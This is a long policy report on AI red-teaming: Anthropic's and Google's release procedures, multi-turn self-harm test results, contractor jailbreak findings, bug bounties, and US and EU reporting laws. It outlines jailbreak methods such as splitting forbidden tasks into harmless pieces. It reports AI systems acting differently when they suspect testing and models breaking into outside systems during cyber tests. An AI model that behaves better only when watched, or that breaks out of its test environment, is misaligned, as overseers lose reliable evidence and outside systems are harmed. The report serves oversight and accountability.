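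Anthropic doesn't follow the full procedure for every launch. It always publishes a system card for a new model, but a Risk Report may come months later. If Anthropic judges that a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant release decisions in the meantime.

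The policy also lets employees report suspected violations anonymously. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports, including unfounded ones. At least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports and not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic must give at least 200 employees each Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to get the full version, but they now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because of the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change weakens a check on the public version, because Anthropic relies partly on employees to notice when that version leaves out something important.

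The policy requires outside review only if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public report omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after a model is in use. Anthropic also hires outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

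Anthropic (2026) makes a rare admission on its policy page that a company's own tests were inadequate. Some tests in the policy's first year omitted basic techniques, such as giving a model many tries and keeping the best result. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. As the arithmetic of repeated attempts shows, omitting this technique can make a model look much safer, or much less capable, than it is.

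### What would make Anthropic stop?

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.

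Anthropic's policy still makes a few firm commitments. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. If a test showed that new filters were weaker, the company would be in breach of its policy. Anthropic also promises to delay a model that could largely automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But the policy sets no attack success rate that would by itself stop a launch.

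The policy doesn't cover self-harm, harassment or sexual content involving children, so it leaves out most of the failures that matter to ordinary users. Anthropic handles these topics under its Usage Policy and reports on them in its system cards. As a result, its published rules are much clearer about who accepts a biological risk than about who decides whether a model's replies to suicidal users are good enough.

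### Multi-turn results for Claude

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives detailed results on those other subjects. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of a user, including the user's goals and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then played that user and tried to steer the new model towards something harmful. A conversation passed only if the new model behaved appropriately throughout.

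Anthropic tested the models through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with one. Each percentage is the share of conversations that passed.

| Model | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
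| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available | 89% (± 5) | Not available |

Fable 5.1 failed in 40% of the self-harm conversations without the system prompt and in 6% with it. Developers who build a product on the API have to write their own instructions, and Anthropic urges them to add comparable safeguards. A company that didn't could easily be offering a much less safe chatbot under its own name.

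The differences between models mean less. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations for these tests, but if the margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals, the self-harm results for Fable 5.1 come from about 50 conversations and the child safety results from about 140. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, yet their API scores for self-harm differ by four points, presumably by chance. The fall on claude.ai from 100% for Fable 5 to 94% for Fable 5.1 amounts to about three conversations, so it may also be chance. Even with no failures in 140 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%.

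Scores for different subjects also aren't comparable, because each subject has its own grading rules. In a new test on covert political influence, for example, Anthropic counts even partial help as a failure. The table therefore doesn't show that Claude is safer with children than with suicidal users. The political influence test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, which provide less information than 160 unrelated conversations would.

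Without a system prompt, the new model did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. When Anthropic's experts read the conversations, they found that the model sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted. It was also somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to accept a harmful request presented as something respectable, such as an academic exercise. The experts didn't find these problems everywhere, but Anthropic says it still has to improve the model's ability to sustain its judgement over a long conversation.

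These scores exclude the filters Anthropic adds to the finished product, so they probably overstate how often a customer could get forbidden help in areas the filters cover. They may also understate what a patient human could do, because a simulated user follows a plan written in advance, whereas GAO's investigators improvised.

### A repair before launch and eleven disputed failures

The card also describes a finding that led to a product change. Reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes told users that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm. Anthropic considered these remarks undesirable, and before the launch it added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt telling the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does.

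Anthropic reports that the instruction "partially mitigated" the problem. It doesn't give the rate of such remarks before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the instruction removed most of them or only a few. The 94% score on claude.ai reflects the whole system prompt. The card also doesn't name the person who judged a partial fix to be enough.

Anthropic and the contractor Trajectory Labs disagreed over what counts as a failure in cybersecurity testing. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks of the model's safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that in all 11, the model had only answered requests that its policy allows. In ten of them, the testers had divided a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and never told the model the real aim. Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, with the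 help of a second, less capable model.

Anthropic argues that the second model supplied the critical steps and that weaker models could probably have supplied the rest. The claim about weaker models is an expectation, not a test result. The contractor could have tested it by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone. If that model had succeeded just as often, the result would have shown that Fable 5.1 added little.

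Under its own policy, Anthropic can fairly say that no safeguard failed. But an attacker wouldn't care about that distinction, and at least some of these sessions would have counted against the company under GAO's method, which judges whether the result was usable. Readers can decide for themselves because Anthropic published the contractor's count and its reasons for rejecting it, rather than only the final count of zero.

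Anthropic's automated attacker avoids some of the usual problems with judges because a program checks whether the attack worked in a sealed test environment. The attacking model can make up to 400 calls to the model under test, is told when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Going back also removes refusals from the conversation, which may matter if, as ADVERSA's results suggest, refusals make further refusals more likely. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 over eight runs per model.

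Another contractor, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could have either good or bad uses. The attacker got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the others. That is a strong result, although with only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%.

### Google's review before launch

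Google's published framework focuses on what a model can do. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the rules used by Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to identify and reduce severe risks. The rules define critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protections. Once a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. Google extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

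This resembles Anthropic's policy and has a similar gap. A model too weak to help with a biological weapon wouldn't need such a review, however badly it treated a distressed teenager. Tests of a model's abilities also don't show how easily someone can get past its refusals. A safety case has to cover both abilities and refusals, since a dangerous ability matters more when the refusals meant to prevent its misuse are weak.

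A safety case would have to address results like Cisco's 73% multi-turn attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Google could reasonably reply that Cisco tested the model without the finished product's filters and that many of Cisco's requests had nothing to do with catastrophic harm. To make that reply convincing, Google would need a multi-turn success rate for the subjects the framework covers, measured with the filters on.

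In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) calls systems "developed and deployed responsibly from the start" the foundation of innovation. This statement describes an intention, and a reader who wants to know whether a particular model was ready must look elsewhere for test results.

### Expert time as a measure

Outside testers can provide some of the information missing from the companies' documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's.

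Measuring the expert time an attack takes has an advantage over measuring the share of bad replies. Each refusal lowers that share, as it did in OpenAI's review of the GAO test, while the time shows how much the refusals delayed the attacker. Measuring time also fits Microsoft's goal of making attacks expensive.

But the number of hours depends on what the experts already know and what access the company gives them. Someone who has broken an earlier model will probably break its successor faster. The hours also cover only the time needed to find a method. If the person who finds it posts it online, the next user may need only minutes. Two models aren't enough to show a trend, and seven hours is less than one working day for a motivated attacker.

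The institute also tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, as did METR and a group called Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. A test of the model without those safeguards therefore can't establish that Fable is safe to release.

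In early testing, those filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked must have been false alarms or requests the company now permits. But the drop alone doesn't confirm Anthropic's claim, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. Checking it would require running the same attacks on both versions.

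Help Net Security also reports that the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, and longer multi-turn tests may give it more clues that it is being tested.

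### Bug bounties and a withdrawn model

Companies also learn about failures through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Anthropic counts bounties among its protections against biological and chemical misuse. Under plans it published in 2024, staff respond to a report of a new jailbreak by retraining the filters and testing them against the new method. If that takes too long, they can change the model's instructions in the meantime, and difficult cases go to human reviewers.

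Bounties produce almost no information about failure rates. People usually report only the attempts that worked, so a company can receive 20 reports without knowing whether they took a hundred tries or a million. The number of reports also depends on how much the company pays and how many people take part, so a drop may mean that the safeguards improved or that the best testers left.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a plan to improve the company's own red team until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This implies that in July 2026 outsiders were still finding some that employees missed.

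A month earlier, Anthropic had disabled the newly launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a single jailbreak found outside the company spread online and attracted regulators' attention, according to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). Hall wrote for 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models. On Fable 5's first day, 0DIN's testers had found that 11 jailbreaks they already knew about worked on it. The same kind of check had found 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

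The fall from 130 to 11 probably reflects a real improvement, but Hall notes that the withdrawal cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The counts also don't distinguish a method that extracts a mild insult from one that extracts instructions for a weapon. 0DIN has a business interest in convincing people that companies need outside testers.

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to turn the method into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. This is more useful than a count of jailbreaks, and it would help a red team and an executive agree on which findings should delay a launch.

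In September, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5. So either the jailbreak that led the company to disable the model fell below the top level of its own severity scale, or Anthropic didn't think it met the scale's definition of a jailbreak. Either way, the company disabled the model over something that didn't have the highest severity rating. If Hall is right about the regulators, public attention may have mattered more than the technical finding, and a tester who reported the same method quietly might have got a different response.

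### Missing attempts, dissent and reasons

Microsoft's paper draws lessons from many products, while Anthropic's documents cover particular models and a current policy, so one would expect more detail in Anthropic's. Comparing them still helps show what an outsider can check.

| Information | Microsoft's 2025 paper | Anthropic's 5.1 card and policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attempts | One of five case studies | Most outside tests, but few multi-turn tests |
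| Number of turns | Not given | A 400-call limit for the automated attacker, but no count for simulated conversations |
| Repairs that fell short | None described | A partial repair for self-harm, without separate figures |
| Internal dissent | None described | Criticism of Risk Reports goes to the board and the Trust |
| Release decision | Not covered | Names the roles that decide on catastrophic risks |

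The missing turn counts would be easy to publish and would make the multi-turn scores much more useful. A product with a 94% pass rate over five turns is very different from one with the same rate over 100 turns. Publishing the average and maximum conversation lengths wouldn't help an attacker.

Anthropic requires internal criticism to accompany a Risk Report to the board. This is a good rule because directors see the objections as well as the conclusion. The policy doesn't require the company to publish the criticism. Some secrecy is reasonable, since employees may write more frankly if they don't expect their words to be published. But the company could publish the number of serious objections and its answers to them without naming anyone or revealing a bypass method.

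Outsiders can also examine the published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, and didn't test the models. Such reviewers can notice that a sample size is missing, but they can't check a published score against the conversations behind it.

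The reasons for a decision are often the hardest part to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks its argument about sabotage by AI systems into numbered claims, so readers can disagree with a particular step. It also has a section on the argument's limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It released Fable 5.1 with the higher rating, and the public can't tell what rating would have changed that decision.

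thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the next system card. The new model did modestly better than its predecessors in an exercise on biological risk, and Anthropic judged that it hadn't crossed the next threshold. Thezvi agreed with that judgement but wanted to know what higher number would have led to a different one. If a company doesn't settle this before the test, it can find reasons to treat almost any result as acceptable, even without meaning to.

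Thezvi disagreed with Anthropic about another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress and decided that the new model didn't meet it. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, although thezvi considered the two models reasonably close. The estimate and the threshold also may not measure the same thing, because the threshold counts faster progress in AI, not higher output from researchers.

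## What the law requires companies to report

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote their own rules for reviewing models before release. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish such rules and follow them. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has had similar requirements since August 2025. These laws mostly concern catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so a company may have no duty to report that its chatbot responds badly to suicidal users.

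Suppose a red team finds before launch that a large company's chatbot breaks its self-harm rules in half of multi-turn tests. That rate is realistic, since Mythos 5 failed in 46% of Anthropic's multi-turn self-harm conversations when it had no system prompt.

### Duties in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced the text in March 2026 with one much closer to California's. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

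| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if they develop or offer models in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Documents due | Public safety framework, public report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Technical documentation and, under the code, a safety framework and a report on each model |
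| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Protection for employees | Ban on retaliation and an anonymous channel, for certain staff | None in the act | EU whistleblower rules, since August 2026 |
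| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that barely qualifies as large would lose 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation of SB 53.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before a launch. The company must follow what it wrote, but the law sets no failure rate that would block a release. Because a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

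For each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders took part in the assessments. A system card can serve as this report. Companies that used to publish these details voluntarily must now by law publish some of them.

### Why the self-harm finding falls outside SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

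A chatbot that gives dangerous replies to suicidal people does none of these. It also harms people one at a time, so 51 deaths after 51 separate conversations wouldn't count as a single incident. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, left out the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The definition apparently excludes GAO's findings too. Conventional explosives aren't on the list of weapons, and a person's attack on the electrical grid using a chatbot's advice doesn't involve a model acting without human oversight. The law also exempts information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and GAO acknowledged that many of the details it obtained were already online.

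The duty to report a "critical safety incident" doesn't normally cover test results either. Most categories of incident require actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These limits can exclude serious events outside the laboratory. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the breach only if it fitted another category, such as deception of the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out the law, concludes that the state needs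 to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals to widen incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state would set the minimum standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposals aren't law, and wider reporting would cover the self-harm finding only if it extended beyond catastrophes.

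New York's act has nearly the same definitions, so the finding falls outside it as well. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act differs from California's mainly in that it requires faster incident reports, lets a state agency write further rules, and does not protect whistleblowers. The Department of Financial Services could use that power to require more detail in reports, but it would probably struggle to extend a law about catastrophes to self-harm. Illinois goes further on checking compliance by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

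### The EU's broader definition of risk

The AI Act comes closer to covering the finding. It requires providers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, document the tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks. A systemic risk can involve harm to public health or fundamental rights, and it doesn't have to involve 50 casualties. But it must come from the model's advanced capabilities and be able to spread widely.

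A company could argue that replies about self-harm have little to do with advanced capabilities, since much weaker chatbots give them too. A regulator could answer that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can damage public health through many individual conversations. The Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Companies must identify other systemic risks themselves, so they make the first judgement about whether self-harm is one.

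If the company treats the finding as a systemic risk, it has to reduce the risk and describe it in the model report for the AI Office. Signatories normally deliver this report by the time the model goes on the market. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If the company does not treat the finding as a systemic risk, it may stay in the company's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

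The EU and California requirements differ more after a model launches. Under the AI Act, a single death is a serious incident if the model led to it, even indirectly. A company that followed the code would have to report a suicide within ten days of learning that it was linked to its model. California's SB 53 would not require a report, because one suicide after a conversation is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control.

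### Laws on companion chatbots

Another California law, SB 243, deals directly with self-harm. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT probably fits the definition, though a company could dispute that.

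The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish details of it. From July 2027, it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals its chatbot made. The report won't include a failure rate, and a chatbot that makes many referrals may still give dangerous replies.

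SB 243 doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. A test showing a 50% failure rate would be strong evidence that the protocol doesn't work, but someone would first have to learn of the test. New York also requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but it doesn't require test results. California's more recent Adam's Law adds requirements to protect children.

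| Law | Write the finding down? | Send it to an authority? | Publish it? | Act on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act | Probably, if it came from the required testing | If the company treats it as a systemic risk, or on request | At most in a summary | If it is a systemic risk |
| SB 243 | No | No | No, only the protocol | The company needs a protocol but no particular success rate |

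Utah's HB 286 would have combined the two kinds of law by requiring large frontier developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under the bill, the self-harm finding would at least have concerned something the company had promised to manage, though publishing a plan is not the same as publishing a failure rate.

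### Employees who report the finding

SB 53 does little to protect an employee who thinks the company is ignoring the result. It covers only staff whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe they are reporting either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A self-harm tester could fail both conditions. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, so the tester would be better protected if the launch also appeared to break SB 243.

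SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the staff it covers. A large developer must let them report anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a demanding standard for a company that gives another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

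Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protections and outside audits, but the final act has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there must rely on the state's general labour law, which covers reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, so a tester would need to show that the company had probably broken the law, not just that the chatbot was unsafe.

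### Courts, regulators and Congress

Internal results also become public through lawsuits, whether or not the law requires a company to report them. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Judges often keep the documents confidential at first, but the public may see them when a judge unseals a filing or a lawyer shows them to a jury, as happened with Meta's report in New Mexico.

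SB 53 exempts the confidential reports it requires from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get them by asking the state. But SB 53 doesn't stop a judge from ordering a company to hand over its own copy.

State attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, so in a consumer-protection case they can compare what a company told the public with what it knew. If the company in the example advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers, the 50% result would be strong evidence of deception. If it had published the result at launch, the deception claim would be much weaker, but the company could still face a negligent-design claim.

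Federal regulators can also order companies to explain how they test chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test them for harm to children.

Congressional committees can subpoena records and question executives in public. Individual members can only ask for records, as Senator Hawley did when he demanded Meta's documents in 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have promised many investigations of technology companies. Senator Hassan's planned hearing on GAO's test could lead to requests for the companies' own results.

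### Does exposure discourage testing?

A company that never tests its chatbot has no damaging results for a lawyer to find. If a company tests, finds a fault and launches anyway, the report is evidence that it knew. This can turn a claim of carelessness into one of deception or deliberate disregard, with higher damages. A cautious company may therefore test less, keep results out of writing, or have its lawyers commission the tests, hoping legal privilege will keep the results secret. Having lawyers commission the tests can also keep the results from the engineers who need them.

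Even a careful company's honest report will include a failure rate that looks bad in court, because no chatbot has a failure rate of zero. Testers who try harder will find a higher rate. A jury may also mistake a red-team failure rate for the rate in ordinary use.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees claimed that, after earlier leaks, company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. The claims do not concern chatbots, and they come from people in dispute with the company.

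However, avoiding tests is also legally risky. Courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about, and the states suing OpenAI accuse it of testing too little. A record of finding and repairing a fault can also help a company defend itself. Anthropic has still published poor scores on self-harm despite the lawsuits. Nobody seems to have measured how legal risk affects testing overall, but it probably discourages testing most at companies that don't expect to act on the results.

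One possible remedy is protected reporting. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them unless they involve a crime or an accident. Hospitals can share analyses of medical errors with specialised safety organisations, and a 2005 federal law keeps those analyses out of most lawsuits. Courts can still obtain the patient's original medical records.

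A similar rule for chatbots could protect an analysis that a company promptly sends to a regulator, but not the underlying conversations or the record of its decision to launch. Without that limit, a company could hide evidence by reporting it, and a bereaved family might never learn that the company had known about a fault. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection if the company released the product without addressing the finding. Federal courts already encourage repairs through a related rule, which generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or the company negligent.

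The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would instead leave tests out of incident reporting. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This would spare a company from filing an incident report every time its red team succeeds. But the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A better exception would end as soon as a test affects people or systems outside it.

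The other approach is to require testing. If every large developer must run and record the same tests, none can skip them to avoid learning something that would increase its legal risk.

### Three federal proposals

No federal law yet requires that kind of testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to powerful models before release and rules out compulsory approval. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies that signed a White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety.

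*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go further. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before employees could use them internally and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

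Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator could report a poor result even if the model had not failed a legal requirement.

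Any of these could make a regulator more likely to learn of the self-harm finding, since someone outside the company would take part in the testing. But evaluators who looked only for help with weapons or cyberattacks would miss it, and SB 53 has the same gap. The result would depend on whether the regulator's tests included long conversations with vulnerable users. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies wouldn't face the new testing rules until the middle of 2028.

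## From a red-team result to a release decision

Even if a law forced every large developer to test its chatbots, someone would still have to decide whether to launch given the failure rate. Official guidance offers little help with that decision. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the European Union, covers neither red teaming nor how to interpret results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* goes further, with a five-step process that starts with developers stating what their safeguards have to achieve.

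A company that sees its red-team results before setting a release standard can choose a standard that the product already meets. Medical researchers dealt with this temptation by registering trials in advance. Kaur (2026) recommends in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AI companies do the same with their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria.

### What a decision-ready report contains

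In this fictional example, a company wants to launch a general chatbot and has tested how it responds to users who mention self-harm. The numbers are also invented.

| Item | Entry in the fictional report |
| --- | --- |
| Product and settings | Version 2.1, system prompt and filters on, ordinary adult accounts |
| Rule | The chatbot must not encourage self-harm or describe methods |
| Testers | Six, including two clinicians; none helped build the product |
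| Attempts | 300 conversations, each with a different scenario |
| Turns | Median 18, maximum 60 |
| Effort to first failure | Nine hours of one tester's time |
| Result | Six conversations failed, and people confirmed all six |
| Judge | An AI model that caught 18 of 20 known failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless conversations |
| Severity | Two failures described methods; four agreed that self-harm brings relief |
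| After the fix | No failures in 300 new conversations; wrongful refusals rose from 0.2% to 0.3% of harmless conversations |
| Unresolved disagreement | One clinician objects that no test lasted longer than a day |

The settings come first because a model can behave very differently when they change, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in Anthropic's tests with and without a system prompt.

A percentage also means little without the number of failures, the number of attempts, and the unit being counted, such as prompts or replies. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers for both failures and attempts. Even exact numbers can mislead. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. But the company had generated five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number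 of harmful replies, so readers can't tell how often a user would get one.

When a tester adapts to each refusal, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt, because its messages depend on one another. Repeating the attempt means starting again with a different tester. By that standard, the 300 fictional conversations are separate attempts only if the testers didn't carry lessons from one conversation to the next, but people naturally carry lessons over.

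Weak testers find few failures, so a company needs to know how good its testers are. It can check by giving them a version of the model it knows is unsafe. If they can't break that version, the fact that they also couldn't break the real product is no evidence of safety. Automated attackers need checking too. Owiredu-Ashley notes that in ADVERSA, the attacking model's own refusals may have made Gemini look more resistant than it was.

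The report should also include the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the type of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as changing the model under test. A company can't conclude that a harm is absent if nobody told the testers to look for it.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight automated judges to score the same 520 replies from a small Llama 3 model. The attack success rate was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another, compared with 5.0% based on a person's labels. The judge with the 7.7% rate flagged 40 replies as successful attacks, but about 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. On a five-point scale, the same scores gave a success rate of 4.6% when a 3 or higher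 counted as a successful attack, but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and checking its verdicts against a small set of human labels.

With those labels, a company can correct the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

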